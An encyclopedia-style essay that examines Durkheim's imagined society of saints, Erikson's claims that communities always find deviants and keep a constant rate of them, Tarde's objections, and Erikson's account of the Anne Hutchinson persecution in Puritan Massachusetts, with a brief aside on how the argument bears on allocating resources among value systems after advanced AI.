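# Durkheim's society of saints and the claim that every community finds someone to exclude

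## What the claim says and the terms it needs

The society of saints is a thought experiment in the sociology of crime, published by the French sociologist Émile Durkheim in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895). Durkheim expected that a community that got rid of its worst conduct would start to punish milder conduct rather than stop punishing people. Among exemplary people, he argued, small faults would cause the scandal that crimes cause elsewhere. The American sociologist Kai Erikson later added the claim that the amount of deviance a community has to deal with stays roughly the same over time.

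Durkheim (1858–1917) wanted to make sociology a science with its own subject matter. He taught the first official sociology courses in France, at Bordeaux from 1887, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Émile Durkheim*. He wrote on the division of labour, suicide and religion, and crime interested him because the way a society punishes reveals what its members have in common. In *Wayward Puritans*, Erikson (1966) applied Durkheim's idea to the court records of seventeenth-century Massachusetts. Erikson spent 45 years at Yale and became better known for studying disasters such as the Buffalo Creek flood in West Virginia. He died in November 2025, aged 94, according to *In Memoriam*, by his colleagues Brown, Edelstein and Kroll-Smith.

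### Deviance, crime and the collective conscience

Deviance is conduct that a group penalises because it breaks the group's standards. Erikson meant conduct that people find "so dangerous or embarrassing or irritating" that they bring special sanctions against whoever engages in it. Whether an act is deviant depends on how other people respond to it, not on the act itself. A violinist who arrives ten minutes late to an orchestra rehearsal may lose part of a day's pay, but if she arrives ten minutes late to a picnic, nobody reacts.

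The same person also holds several standards at once. In Erikson's example, a man may disinherit his son for breaking with family tradition and shun a neighbour for flouting a local custom, but he has to put both standards aside when he sits on a jury.

Under this definition, a count of deviants measures punishment, and it measures behaviour only indirectly. The count includes an innocent man whom a court hangs for poisoning, but not a poisoner whom nobody suspects.

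Crime is the part of deviance that law punishes. Durkheim's account of it rests on the collective conscience, his term for the beliefs and feelings that the average members of a society share. (The French *conscience* means both "conscience" and "consciousness", and English writers have used both.) These beliefs and feelings are spread across the whole population, not housed in any institution, and they outlast the individuals who hold them. In *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893), Durkheim called an act criminal when it "offends strong and defined states of the collective conscience".

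Both adjectives narrow the definition of crime. Incest aroused general aversion in Durkheim's day, but he classed it as merely immoral because he thought a crime had to offend stronger feelings. Neglecting one's parents offends a strong feeling, but it isn't treated as a crime because filial love is too vague an ideal for a penal code to spell out.

Durkheim deliberately left harm out of his definition of crime. Many peoples have punished eating certain meats or letting a sacred fire die down, though neither endangers anyone. A stock-market crash can disrupt a society more than a single murder does, even if nobody goes to prison for it. He concluded that an act "is a crime because we reprove it", and that most people have this backwards when they suppose we condemn the act because it is a crime.

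Some offences fit this definition badly. Hunting out of season and overloading a wagon leave most people unmoved, but the state punishes them anyway. Durkheim refused to treat such offences as a second kind of crime. He argued that a government draws its authority from the shared beliefs it defends, and can then use that authority to create offences of its own. This reply may save the definition, but it concedes that officials can lengthen the list of crimes without any change in what the public feels. A longer list is therefore not by itself a sign of stricter morals.

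### Four claims and what would test them

Durkheim and Erikson between them made four claims about punishment. They are easy to confuse, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The *inevitability claim* is that every community will treat some conduct as an offence. A single clear case of a group that had the power to punish but penalised nobody over a long period would refute it. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because informal penalties such as gossip and snubs leave few records. The best support would come from finding penalties in the communities that seem least likely to need them. As worded, the claim could hold even in a town that outlaws murder and has no murderers. Durkheim made the stronger claim that in every society some people behave in ways that get them punished.

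The *replacement claim* is that when serious offences become rare, a community starts treating lesser ones as serious. Supporting evidence would show serious offences falling first, and then new penalties for conduct that people used to let pass. It would count against the claim if serious offences fell and minor faults stayed unpunished, or if new penalties arrived while serious crime was as common as ever, since a shortage of crime could not then have caused them. Erikson imagined police who could contain most of the crimes they now deal with, and doctors who could cure most mental disorders. He thought the agencies of control would then turn to other behaviour, some of which nobody had called deviant before.

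The *constancy claim*, which is Erikson's own, is that the share of people whom a community treats as offenders stays about the same over time. To test it, a researcher needs counts of offenders and inhabitants, both covering decades. A flat rate supports the claim, more strongly if laws and conduct changed a good deal over the same period. A rate that doubles and stays doubled counts against it. Erikson's phrase "fairly constant" doesn't specify how much the rate can vary before the claim fails, so for a fair test the researcher would have to set that limit before looking at the numbers.

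His reasoning suggests a second test. A community can handle only as many offenders as its courts, cells and hospital beds allow, and he supposed that it adjusts whom it counts as an offender until that capacity is filled. If so, a town that doubles the size of its jail should soon jail more people, even if no one's behaviour changes. Durkheim did not hold the constancy claim. He argued only that each type of society has some normal level of crime, and he reported that crime in France had risen by nearly 300 per cent since the start of the nineteenth century.

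The *usefulness claim* is that punishing offenders benefits the group by strengthening or clarifying its shared standards. Durkheim's illustration was a small town after a scandal, where people stop each other in the street and visit each other's homes to share their indignation. Erikson put more weight on information. He thought people learn their group's limits by watching officials confront someone who has crossed them. He suggested that deviance might help keep a society stable "in controlled quantities", but he did not think his argument justified calling it "functional".

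Evidence that punishment is useful to a group would have to come from comparing groups that punished an offence with similar groups that let it go. The groups that punished should afterwards agree more closely on the rule or cooperate better. If they do not, or if their members quarrel over the punishment, that would count against the claim. Public indignation is weak evidence either way, because people can enjoy an outrage together and be no more united a month later.

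Usefulness and inevitability are particularly easy to confuse. Durkheim warned, in the same book that describes the society of saints, that showing what a social practice is good for does not explain why it arose. Proof that punishment binds groups together would therefore not show that every group must punish. Even if every group inevitably punishes, it does not follow that any group benefits from it.

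An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. A village of 1,000 people punishes twelve of them a year, ten for theft and two for brawling, and then theft stops.

| What happens next | Inevitability | Replacement | Constancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers go on punishing two brawlers a year | holds | fails | fails |
| They also begin to fine people who borrow tools without asking, three a year | holds | holds | fails |
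| They fine ten such borrowers a year | holds | holds | holds |
| They leave borrowers alone, but a tavern opens and the brawlers rise to twelve a year | holds | fails | holds |
| Brawling stops as well, and they punish nobody | fails | fails | fails |

A real village that matched the last row for long enough would refute the inevitability claim. Replacement and constancy are better read as tendencies, so a few villages that went the other way would not necessarily refute them.

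The table has no column for usefulness because the counts can't show whether the fines are useful. Ten fines a year for borrowing without asking might teach everyone to ask first and make people more willing to lend. The same ten fines might also divide the village into families who share their tools and families who go to court over them.

### Absolute and relative standards

Whether a community can run out of offenders depends largely on whether its standard is absolute or relative. An absolute standard excludes anyone on the wrong side of a fixed line. If a swimming club turns away people who cannot swim fifty metres, it may turn away nobody once everyone has had enough lessons. A relative standard excludes the worst of those who remain, however good they are, so a club that drops its slowest member every summer will keep dropping someone even when all its members are excellent swimmers.

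Erikson leaned towards the relative view. He wrote that the "worst" people in a community at any given time count as its criminals, however they compare with a universal standard. He then described deviance as behaviour at the outer edge of the group's experience, which differs from his original definition by penalties. Every group has an outer edge, so if deviance means only being on that edge, the inevitability claim is true by definition and no observation could count against it. The definition by penalties is safer because it allows for a group that recognises its oddest members but does not penalise them.

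Durkheim's saints are a less obvious case. They judge each act against a line, as any court does, rather than ranking members and punishing whoever comes last, but they punish much smaller faults than ordinary people would. The punishment threshold is the point on a scale of conduct beyond which a society punishes. On any particular day it works as an absolute standard. But if people lower it each time conduct improves, the result over a century may be hard to distinguish from the swimming club that always drops somebody. An observer can't tell which kind of standard a society uses by looking at its laws once, and has to wait until conduct improves to see whether the threshold moves.

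### Acts, persons and value systems

"Exclusion" can also mean different things. The mildest form is a penalty for an act, as when the villager who borrowed a net pays a fine and is back on the quay the next morning. A more severe form removes the person from the community by banishment, prison or death.

In practice, punishing someone for an act can lead to excluding him as a person. Erikson pointed out that a man whom a court labels a thief may have spent only a moment of his life stealing, yet "thief" becomes the main thing his neighbours know about him. The trial gives him that status ceremonially, and there is no comparable ceremony for removing it. Erikson also doubted that expulsion would reduce the number of offenders. If a community banished or executed its most marginal members, he expected either that new offenders would take their place or that the authorities would turn their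 attention to some new kind of behaviour.

A community can also deny a value system any share of resources. A value system is a set of ultimate aims or moral views that a person, group or AI would use resources to promote. Suppose the village divides its harbour profits each year among a chapel, a school and a society for restoring old boats, and gives nothing to a sect that wants all fishing to end. The village neither fines nor expels the sect's members, who vote and trade like everyone else. The village might also jail a churchgoer for brawling and still pay for the chapel roof. Evidence that communities always find acts to penalise therefore does not by itself show that they always find a value system to exclude.

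Whether the standard is relative or absolute matters for a post-AI order, meaning the institutions that would allocate power and resources once AI far exceeds human ability. Those institutions would have to decide which value systems get a share of the future. A relative standard would always exclude some value system, but under an absolute one they might reach a point where every remaining system got a share.

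Durkheim wrote mostly about acts, but he also considered conflicts between convictions. He thought that people who hold a belief dear cannot face the opposite belief calmly. They argue against it, keep their distance from it, or drive it out of their society. He allowed that this does not always happen. Sympathy between the two sides may be stronger than their disagreement, or they may tolerate each other because both see that neither can win. He believed the tolerance that ends religious wars is often of this second kind.

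## Durkheim's imagined community of saints

Durkheim used the saints to support his conclusion that crime is normal, which he said had disconcerted him for a long time. The criminologists of his day explained crime in different ways, but they all considered it a kind of social illness. Durkheim argued against them in the third chapter of *The Rules of Sociological Method*, which had come out as a journal article the year before the book. He meant the chapter to teach sociologists how to tell health from illness in a society, and he chose crime as his main example because it seemed the plainest case of illness.

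### What "normal" means

Durkheim called a social fact normal for societies of a given type and stage of development if it occurs in the average one. He said sociologists should then check this by showing that the fact arises from the general conditions of life in those societies. The check matters most when a society is changing, because a practice can persist out of habit after the conditions that produced it have gone. Durkheim's example was the unorganised state of Europe's economies, which existed everywhere but would still be morbid if it was a relic of an older social structure.

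"Normal" in this sense doesn't mean good, or even useful. Durkheim pointed out that less violent childbirth would be better for women, but the violence comes with the human body and is therefore normal. People detest pain, he added, but a creature that never felt any would be a monster. He expected readers to accuse him of defending crime, and replied in advance that if crime is normal, it is just as normal for societies to punish it.

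Crime easily passes the first part of the test, since Durkheim knew of no society without it. For it to pass the second part, he had to show that the conditions of social life make crime unavoidable. The community of saints is part of his argument for this.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the definition of crime in *The Division of Labor in Society* and can be set out as follows:

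1. A crime is an act that offends strong and clearly defined feelings shared by the members of a society.
2. People will stop committing a crime only when every one of them has the feeling it offends, strongly enough to overcome whatever pulls the other way.
3. The feeling cannot grow in likely offenders alone. They draw it from the community, so it has to grow in everybody.
4. Lesser faults offend the same feeling more weakly. As the feeling grows, people react to faults they used to let pass, and some of these become crimes.
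5. People never become identical, so no set of feelings can be strong and uniform enough to prevent every fault, down to the smallest.
6. Some people will therefore always differ from the common type, and their society will treat some of the differences as criminal.

Durkheim illustrated the third step with murder. He argued that murderers would disappear only if the horror of bloodshed grew in the parts of society that produce them, which could happen only if it grew throughout society. He added that the absence of crime would itself strengthen this horror, because a rule seems more worthy of respect when nobody breaks it. He gave this point only one sentence, but his argument may depend on it more than he realised.

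For the fourth step, Durkheim compared theft with mere *indélicatesse*, unscrupulous conduct over property that stops short of stealing. Both offend respect for what belongs to others. The law punished the thief, while a man who drew up or carried out a contract dishonestly faced only public blame or a civil suit. If respect for property became strong enough to stop all theft, Durkheim reasoned, people would begin to treat the man who was dishonest over a contract as a criminal.

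As an extreme case, Durkheim asked his readers to imagine a perfect monastery of exemplary people. Nobody there robs or kills, but trivial faults cause as much scandal as crimes do outside, and if the community has the power to judge and punish, it will call these faults crimes and treat them as such. He compared the saints to a thoroughly honourable man, who judges his own smallest lapses as severely as most people judge real offences. The passage is a few sentences long and mentions no actual monastery. Erikson later applied it to the Puritans.

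Durkheim gave one historical example, about respect for persons. He wrote that violence used to be more common because people cared less about individual dignity. As they cared more, he argued, violence became rarer and the penal code expanded to cover calumny, insults, slander and deception. This is the pattern the replacement claim predicts, but he gave no dates or figures, so a reader can't tell whether violence fell first, or whether insults entered the code for an unrelated reason.

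In the fifth step, Durkheim answers the objection that if feelings can become strong enough to stop theft, they could also become strong enough to stop dishonest contracts, and then every smaller fault. He replied that people differ in their bodies, ancestry, surroundings and the influences on them, and that even the most uniform societies contain some originality.

### What the text says about crime rates

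None of the six steps specifies how many offenders there will be. The saints are as scandalised as other people, but Durkheim did not say that they punish as many of their neighbours. He thought it "perhaps not impossible" to work out the normal level of crime for each type of society, but he never did so.

He cited the rise of crime in nineteenth-century France for a limited purpose. If crime declined as societies advanced, someone might argue that it had been normal once but was on its way out. The French figures counted against that idea. (Taken literally, a rise of 300 per cent is a fourfold increase. The magistrate and sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who attacked the chapter in 1895, took it to mean that crime had almost tripled in fifty years.)

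Tarde also took Durkheim to be saying that the increase in crime was normal. In their exchange, published in Portuguese by a Brazilian journal as *Crime e castigo*, Durkheim denied having written this. He pointed to a sentence in the chapter that gives an excessive crime rate as an example of an abnormal form of crime. One English translation of the book prints "normal forms" here, which must be a slip. An older translation has "abnormal forms", as does Durkheim's own quotation of the sentence, and in the next sentence of the chapter he calls such an excess morbid. In a later note, which cites his 1897 book *Suicide*, he added that the century's increase in crime had on the whole been pathological, though some increase in certain crimes might be normal.

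Durkheim also thought that crime could be too low as well as too high, which means he did not think its rate was constant. He wrote that a marked drop below the normal level was no cause for congratulation because it went together with some social disturbance, and that assaults were rarest in times of scarcity.

### Socrates and the usefulness of crime

After arguing that crime must exist, Durkheim argued in *The Rules* that it also does some good. The benefit is almost the reverse of the one in the usefulness claim, where punishing offenders strengthens shared standards. Morality has to change as the conditions of life change, and it can change only if the feelings behind it are moderate. A society without any crime would need feelings more intense than any in history. Nobody would dare to challenge them, so its morality could not change. Durkheim concluded that the idealist who is ahead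 of his time can express himself only if the criminal who is behind it is possible too.

Sometimes the idealist is also the criminal. Socrates broke Athenian law, and Durkheim called his condemnation "entirely just". But Durkheim also thought that Socrates's crime, independence of thought, helped to prepare a new morality, which the Athenians needed because their traditions no longer suited the way they lived. He said much the same of medieval heretics, arguing that Europeans gained freedom of thought because people had broken the rules against it while they were still in force.

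In his reply to Tarde, Durkheim added that strong moral feelings can interfere with other things a society needs. A nation whose respect for human life passed a certain point could not fight a war, and too much pity for animals would stop experiments on them. He also stressed that criminals only sometimes anticipate a new morality.

The word "sometimes" matters because the example of Socrates doesn't show that burglary is useful. The case for ordinary crime rests on the argument about flexibility, which treats crime as a sign that people's feelings are flexible, not as the cause of that flexibility. If a town ends burglary by fitting better locks, its citizens will be as open to new moral ideas as before. Durkheim showed at most that a society would lose its ability to change if it ended crime by giving everyone an overpowering conscience.

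Durkheim challenged Tarde to prove that anyone could change morals without, almost inevitably, being a criminal. This is easier to prove than Durkheim supposed. A campaigner who persuades a parliament to give more people the vote may scandalise half the country without breaking a law. Durkheim could answer that the established morality always condemns its reformers, but many of them would then be merely unpopular, not criminal.

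### Tarde's objections

Tarde (1843–1904) was better known than Durkheim in 1895. He had made his name with a theory that social life spreads by imitation, and from 1894 he headed judicial statistics at the French Ministry of Justice. He later gave Durkheim the data for *Suicide*.

Tarde thought it absurd to equate the normal with the general. By that standard, he argued, illness would be normal because every animal falls ill at some time, and ignorance would have been healthier than learning at the start of the century, when the average person could not read or write. He added sarcastically that England must be growing unwell, since its crime had fallen by 10 to 12 per cent in ten years. Durkheim did not address the English example. He replied that people have different illnesses, which cancel out in the average type and leave only the limited power to resist disease that any healthy creature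 has.

Tarde also asked what right a society had to punish thieves and murderers if they kept it healthy and so deserved its thanks. Durkheim answered that he had never denied the harm that crime does. He argued that a thing can be useful in one way and harmful in another, and that punishment makes up for the harm. Borrowing a phrase of Tarde's, he said that crime and punishment are normal together, as an inseparable couple.

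Tarde predicted the opposite of what Durkheim did about the saints. He thought that a society without serious crime would lose the habit of punishing. If someone committed a grave offence, the others would expel him, as a circle of honest card players expels a cheat, and the courts would go on overlooking small faults. He expected security to make people more relaxed. He believed that relations between men and women were safest in America and England, where they mixed most freely, and that in a world without fraud people would stop suspecting it in every risky venture. In his experience, honest people turned severe when some kind of crime was spreading fast. This is plausible, but Tarde had hardly more evidence for it than Durkheim had for his claim about the monastery.

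Tarde also conceded that public opinion would become stricter and harder to please, and he saw no harm in that. But deviance includes anything a group penalises, whether by snubs or by prison sentences. A society in which opinion grows stricter as crime disappears is therefore close to Durkheim's monastery, and even Tarde's card players still have someone to expel. On this point the two men disagreed mainly about whether the courts would follow public opinion.

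### More offences, milder punishments

Tarde believed that the courts of his day were already becoming more lenient. He wrote that a local court now imposed a fine of sixteen francs for some thefts that a court in the same town would have punished by hanging 150 years earlier.

Durkheim replied that he had been writing about which acts people treat as crimes, not about how harshly they punish them. The two can move in opposite directions. He argued that as people's sympathy for human beings grows, they become more sensitive to small injuries and begin to punish offences they used to excuse. But they also pity the culprit more, because punishment injures a human being too, so they become reluctant to punish severely.

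Durkheim returned to the subject of punishment in his essay "Two Laws of Penal Evolution" (1901). The first law is that punishments are harsher in less developed societies and under more absolute governments. The second is that imprisonment tends to replace other punishments. His evidence ran from ancient Egypt and India to modern France. Egyptian executioners wounded some criminals with sharpened stakes before burning them alive. Republican Rome had few capital crimes and seldom added torture to an execution. Roman punishments became harsher again under the emperors, when adultery and incest became capital crimes.

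Durkheim now thought that sympathy alone could not explain the milder punishments. People are bound to feel more for a victim than for his attacker, so growing sympathy should have made punishments harsher. His new explanation distinguished two kinds of crime. Early penal law dealt mainly with offences against gods, rulers and traditions, and people trying to appease a god care little about one man's suffering. Modern law deals mainly with offences against other people, which puts criminal and victim on the same level, so pity for the criminal can have some effect. Durkheim warned that punishments would not keep getting milder until they disappeared.

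Durkheim's 1901 essay makes it harder to tell how severely the monastery of saints would punish faults. If the faults are mostly offences against other people, the saints should punish many small things gently. But many faults in a monastery are offences against God, and by the essay's reasoning pity would then do little to soften the penalties. The passage in *The Rules* mentions scandal and punishment but does not specify how severe the punishment would be.

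### Other ways for a crime to disappear

The argument is weakest at its second step, where Durkheim assumed that a crime can end only because the feeling against it has grown stronger. Without that assumption, he has no reason to expect people to turn on lesser faults. Crimes can also end because people no longer have the opportunity or motive to commit them.

Suppose a town gives up cash and robbers stop attacking people for their wallets. Nobody in the town has come to respect property more, so the argument gives no reason to expect the townspeople to start treating sharp business practice as a crime. The same holds if thieves become prosperous enough not to need to steal. The first four steps predict that new crimes will replace old ones only when the old ones disappear because people's consciences have grown stronger.

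Durkheim's own examples suggest that some crimes can become rarer without any change in how people feel about them. He believed that hungry people commit fewer assaults, and hunger presumably doesn't increase their respect for human dignity. In lectures at Bordeaux in 1892–93, he sorted crimes into four types and labelled insults and assaults "alcoholic", according to *La typologie des crimes dans les Leçons de sociologie criminelle de Durkheim*. The paper draws on notes by his nephew Marcel Mauss that came to light in 2018. If drink causes assaults, a shortage of drink should reduce them, even if people feel the same about violence.

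Tarde came close to making this objection in 1895. He wrote that ending crime would not require everyone to share a far more intense collective feeling, because a radical reform of the courts and prisons would be enough. He gave no evidence that any reform could achieve so much, but his claim directly challenged the second step, and Durkheim missed it. In his reply, Durkheim said he could find only one sentence in Tarde's article that addressed his argument. That sentence, which comes just before the remark about courts and prisons, made a comparison with the end of slavery, and Durkheim dismissed it because slavery had not been a crime.

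An offence can also disappear because people stop minding it. As a young king, Louis IX of France wanted to brand blasphemers on the forehead and pierce their tongues. If a country stops prosecuting blasphemy because few people are still shocked by it, the feeling against it has weakened, and by Durkheim's reasoning people should also grow more tolerant of lesser irreverence. Durkheim knew that this happened on a large scale, since the decline of religious offences is central to his 1901 essay.

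The best defence of the second step is Durkheim's remark that a rule gains respect when nobody breaks it. If that is right, it hardly matters why theft stopped. After thirty years without a theft, people would find even a small liberty with someone else's property shocking. But the remark fits badly with a passage from his earlier book, quoted in *The Durkheimian Tradition in the Sociology of Law*, where he wrote that the real function of punishment is to preserve social cohesion by "sustaining the common consciousness in all its vigour". If shared feelings need punishment to sustain them, they should fade in a society with nobody to punish. Durkheim never settled which of the two effects is stronger. Studying a community where some offence disappeared for practical reasons could help answer this.

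The fourth step also has a weakness. Durkheim held that the feeling against small faults rises with the feeling against serious ones, because it is only a weaker form of the same feeling. The two often do rise together, but people can also draw a sharper line between small faults and serious ones. Members of a family may be horrified by theft and still take each other's umbrellas without asking.

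Even if both feelings do rise together, the last step follows only if they rise by enough. Suppose a society punishes everything above 6 on a scale of conduct from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst, and its worst members reach 9. Feelings then grow stronger, and the worst conduct falls to 3. The society still has offenders if its threshold for punishment drops to 2, but it has none if the threshold drops only to 4, even though everyone has become stricter. Durkheim gave reasons to expect both numbers to fall, but none to expect that the threshold will always fall far enough. People will always differ from one another, but this doesn't guarantee that there will be offenders, since they may differ only in ways that nobody minds.

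### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Defining a crime as whatever a society punishes doesn't make it true that every society has crimes. Under that definition, the thesis means that every society punishes something, which could still be false. The saints' faults would count as crimes if they were punished, but the definition doesn't establish that the saints would punish them.

Durkheim made a more troubling claim in the preface to *The Rules*, that a society with no system of punishment would have to lack moral unity to a degree "incompatible with the existence of society". Defenders of the thesis might then dismiss any group that punished nobody as not really a society, and no evidence could count against the thesis. To avoid this, researchers should decide which groups count as societies before finding out whether they punish.

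Durkheim's appeal to strong feelings also risks being circular. He explained new crimes by saying that people's feelings had grown stronger, but the easiest evidence of stronger feelings to find is that people have begun to punish new things. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the feelings separately, for instance by asking people how wrong they think various acts are before and after a law changes.

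### Later criticisms

The sociologist Kenneth Smith, in *Criminology and the Collective Consciousness of Society*, argued that Durkheim had failed to separate crime from punishment. In Smith's view, it is punishment that benefits a modern society, and crime is always harmful. A fair reply on Durkheim's behalf is that punishment needs someone to punish, which is why he treated the two together, and that the benefit he saw in Socrates' case came from the offence, not the execution. But Smith's criticism does count against any suggestion that a society should regret a decline in burglary, since it would lose some occasions for shared indignation but may have others.

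Smith also doubted that modern societies share their feelings as widely as Durkheim supposed. In 2011 a British court sentenced a young man to sixteen months in prison after he swung from a flag on the Cenotaph, the national war memorial, during a student demonstration. Smith thought many people were outraged, perhaps a slight majority hardly cared, and a few rather admired the man. These proportions are Smith's impressions, not survey results. If they are roughly right, a court can severely punish an act that much of the public is indifferent to, which is awkward for Durkheim's theory that punishment stems from shared feeling.

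Durkheim's best reply would be that respect for flags has dropped out of the collective conscience while the horror of murder has stayed in it. Smith's findings give Durkheim some support. When Smith looked for feelings that the British still share, he found them in everyday irritations, such as adults cycling on the pavement and people dropping litter. This sounds a little like the monastery, but it would support the replacement claim only if people had begun to mind litter more as serious crime became rarer, and Smith's examples don't show that.

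A broader criticism applies to any explanation of crime by its usefulness. Even if crime helps keep morality flexible, burglars don't break into houses for that reason, and any benefit comes after the burglary. The benefit could explain why crime persists only if some process linked the two, for example if societies that stamped out crime had become too rigid to survive. Durkheim described no such process, but he didn't need one for the inevitability claim, because none of the six steps involves usefulness.

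Garland (1983), in *Durkheim's Theory of Punishment*, argued that the usual criticisms of Durkheim rested on a mistaken idea of what a theory is, and that critics who appealed to the facts misunderstood how theories relate to them. This argument may well protect Durkheim's general approach to punishment. It offers less protection to his claim that people start to punish small faults when serious crimes become rare, because court records and monastic rules can show whether they did.

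## Three persecutions in Puritan Massachusetts

Erikson studied a real counterpart to Durkheim's imagined community of saints, the Puritans who settled Massachusetts from 1630. They called themselves saints, had the power to judge and punish, and left detailed records of how they used it. *Wayward Puritans* describes their persecution of Anne Hutchinson's followers in 1636–38, Quakers from 1656, and supposed witches in Salem in 1692. Erikson used these cases to argue that a community is likely to persecute people when it is no longer sure what it stands for.

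### How a group learns its limits

Boundary maintenance is Erikson's idea that people learn their group's limits by watching officials confront deviants. He pointed out that few people have read a statute on theft, but most have a fair idea of where honest trade ends because they have heard about cases. People can also learn their group's limits from an excommunication, a court martial or a meeting of psychiatrists about a patient, just as they can from a criminal trial. He also noticed that Western countries stopped punishing criminals in the town square almost exactly when newspapers spread, though he acknowledged that this might be a coincidence.

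People have to keep learning a group's limits because they move. Leaders and neighbours change, and each new generation has to find out what its elders will tolerate. Erikson compared these limits to an article of common law, which stays meaningful only if it is repeatedly tested and defended.

He also expected each community's offenders to reflect what it values most, so that a society that prizes property would have many thieves and one that prizes correct doctrine would have many heretics. He argued that people watch hardest for the conduct they fear and punish it most severely, and that some rebels choose an offence because it violates what their neighbours value. His favourite example came from the Boston minister Cotton Mather, who remarked in the 1690s that the witches seemed to have copied the Congregational churches, with a baptism, a supper and officers of their own. The example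 is weaker than it looks because Mather relied on confessions that frightened Puritans had made to Puritan judges. The likeness may show only that the accused and their judges had heard the same sermons.

A boundary crisis is a period when a group is unsure what it stands for. It may begin with a shift of power inside the group or a new adversary outside it, and Erikson expected a "crime wave" to follow. He used the phrase loosely to mean a burst of publicity and alarm, with or without more offences. He tested the constancy claim separately, with court records. A crisis can also make an existing boundary urgent without creating a new one. Over the course of the Second World War, Americans' concern shifted from the line between democracy and fascism to the line between democracy and communism. Both lines already existed, but the second had suddenly become urgent, and Erikson thought the investigations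 of the McCarthy years were partly an attempt to find out where it lay.

He suspected that deviance was useful because it has lasted through centuries of change. He reasoned that strong forces must be keeping it going, presumably because it helps the culture survive. He was right not to call it "functional" on that basis, since harmful things like the common cold have also lasted for centuries.

Erikson conceded that deviants are not the only means of marking a boundary. A war draws attention to the line between a group and its enemy, and a religious ritual or a dance can act out the difference between "we" and "they". Some societies set aside festival days when people may curse the gods and eat forbidden food, or have special clubs whose members are supposed to break the ordinary rules. If nobody is punished, none of this counts as deviance, but everyone still sees where the line is. Erikson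 believed that groups mark their boundaries mainly through confrontations with deviants, but he didn't compare these confrontations with the alternatives. His theory therefore gives less support to the claim that exclusion is inevitable than it first seems to, because a group that needs to display its limits might do so with a festival instead of by excluding someone.

### Earlier versions of the idea

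Erikson had published a first version of the argument in 1959 with the sociologist Robert Dentler, in a paper on small groups, *The Functions of Deviance in Groups*. They drew on studies of Quaker work projects and squads of army recruits. They argued that groups encourage and sustain some deviant behaviour, that this behaviour helps to keep the group in balance, and that groups resist losing a deviant member. They thought that groups channel a person's existing motives for misbehaving rather than create them.

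Their third proposition, that groups resist expelling deviant members, fits Massachusetts badly. The colony's rulers banished Hutchinson and deported Quakers as soon as they caught them. A squad that tolerates its oddest recruit and a government that expels its critics may both be marking a boundary, but the theory doesn't specify when a group will tolerate deviants and when it will expel them.

An older source is *The Psychology of Punitive Justice* (1918) by the American philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead, whose argument starts from hostility. In his account, people forget their conflicting interests when someone shouts "stop thief", because for a moment they are all property owners facing a robber. He thought a criminal unites a community that humanitarian projects would divide or bore. He wrote that society would seemingly fall apart without criminals, but admitted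 that this was an exaggeration because it ignored the many interests people were coming to share for other reasons.

Mead was much more interested than Durkheim in the harm this unity does. People who have joined forces against a thief come to treat property as sacred because they have all defended it, and they stop asking what it is good for. A man may be ready to die for his country and still evade its taxes. Mead also didn't believe that anyone could hate the sin and love the sinner, so he thought a community that united against criminals couldn't also bring them back into normal life. He preferred the juvenile courts of his day, where a judge sat down with the child, the family and the parole officer to work out what had gone wrong.

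This fits poorly with the idea that punishment teaches a group its standards. If Mead was right, the crowd learns whom to hate but very little about what it is protecting.

### The colony

Massachusetts Bay began as a trading company. In 1630 its Puritan shareholders took its charter across the Atlantic and used it as a constitution, with John Winthrop, a Suffolk landowner, as governor. Between fifteen and twenty thousand people followed within ten years. They were Congregationalists, who believed that each congregation should run its own affairs and admit only people who could show that God had chosen them. From 1631 only church members could become voters. The settlers hoped to reform Christianity by their example, and Winthrop told them they would be "as a City upon a Hill". Erikson valued the colony as a kind of laboratory because it was small, isolated and unusually well documented.

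### Anne Hutchinson and the Antinomians

Hutchinson arrived in Boston a few years after the founders and held meetings at her house to discuss the Sunday sermon. As many as eighty people came. By 1636 she was saying that John Cotton and John Wheelwright, her relative by marriage, were the only ministers in the colony fit to preach.

The quarrel was about how God saves people. Under what Puritans called the covenant of works, God had promised Adam eternal life in return for obedience, and Adam had broken the agreement. Under the covenant of grace, God chose some people to save, whatever they had done. In England the Puritans had used the covenant of grace against the bishops, since believers whom God has chosen directly don't need a church hierarchy to be saved. Hutchinson now used it against the Puritans' own ministers, accusing them of preaching the covenant of works because they treated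 good conduct and obedience to the church as signs of salvation.

This mattered politically because the ministers helped decide who had truly been converted, and so who could vote. Erikson placed the boundary crisis at this point, when an opposition movement had become a government and its old emphasis on the individual conscience had become dangerous to it. Few people could have explained the change, and Winthrop thought hardly anyone understood what the two sides disagreed about. Hutchinson's opponents called her party Antinomians, an old name for heretics who thought grace had freed them from the law.

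At first the party was strong. It included most of the Boston church and the young governor, Henry Vane. Some Boston men refused to serve in the war against the Pequots because their chaplain preached works. But Winthrop won back the governorship in 1637. To keep out reinforcements, his side then passed a law against strangers staying more than three weeks without permission. They also called a synod of ministers, which identified 82 "unsafe opinions" and nine "unwholesome expressions" in 24 days.

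In November 1637 the General Court, the colony's legislature, acted within days. It banished Wheelwright and Hutchinson, took the vote from eight men, dismissed two Boston deputies and ordered 75 men, 58 of them from Boston, to hand in their weapons. Its pretext was a petition in Wheelwright's favour that had been in its files for eight months.

Hutchinson's trial began without a definite charge. Winthrop accused her of breaking the commandment to honour her father and mother, reasoning that the magistrates were the fathers of the colony. She argued so well that he said he did not mean to debate with women. The next day she asked for the ministers to repeat their evidence on oath, which outraged them, and Cotton testified that he did not remember her saying what they had reported. The case was close to collapse when she declared that God spoke to her directly. Every respectable Puritan minister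 believed that the age of revelation was over, so the court at last had something to convict her of. Only two members voted against banishing her, and one abstained. When she asked the reason, Winthrop answered that the court "knows wherefore and is satisfied".

Erikson took that answer literally. He thought the judges knew she had crossed a line but had no name for it, and that the verdict served in place of one. He saw her second trial, before the Boston church in March 1638, as almost pure ceremony. Her party was already defeated, but the ministers still spent two sessions arguing with her about the immortality of the soul. When she recanted, they refused to believe her, and the church excommunicated her for lying.

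The church trial is Erikson's best evidence, because by then Hutchinson was no danger to anyone. But Congregational churches regularly disciplined members for false doctrine, and her pastor, John Wilson, had personal reasons to be harsh, since she had humiliated him in his own church. The synod is a bigger problem for Erikson's argument, because it shows that the colony's leaders could put their objections into words. They listed 82 errors in writing two or three months before her civil trial. Erikson himself called the list an explicit outline of the orthodoxy that the magistrates were about to defend.

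The punishments settled the immediate quarrel. Vane had already sailed for England, Cotton joined the winning side, and the ministers kept their power to decide who was saved.

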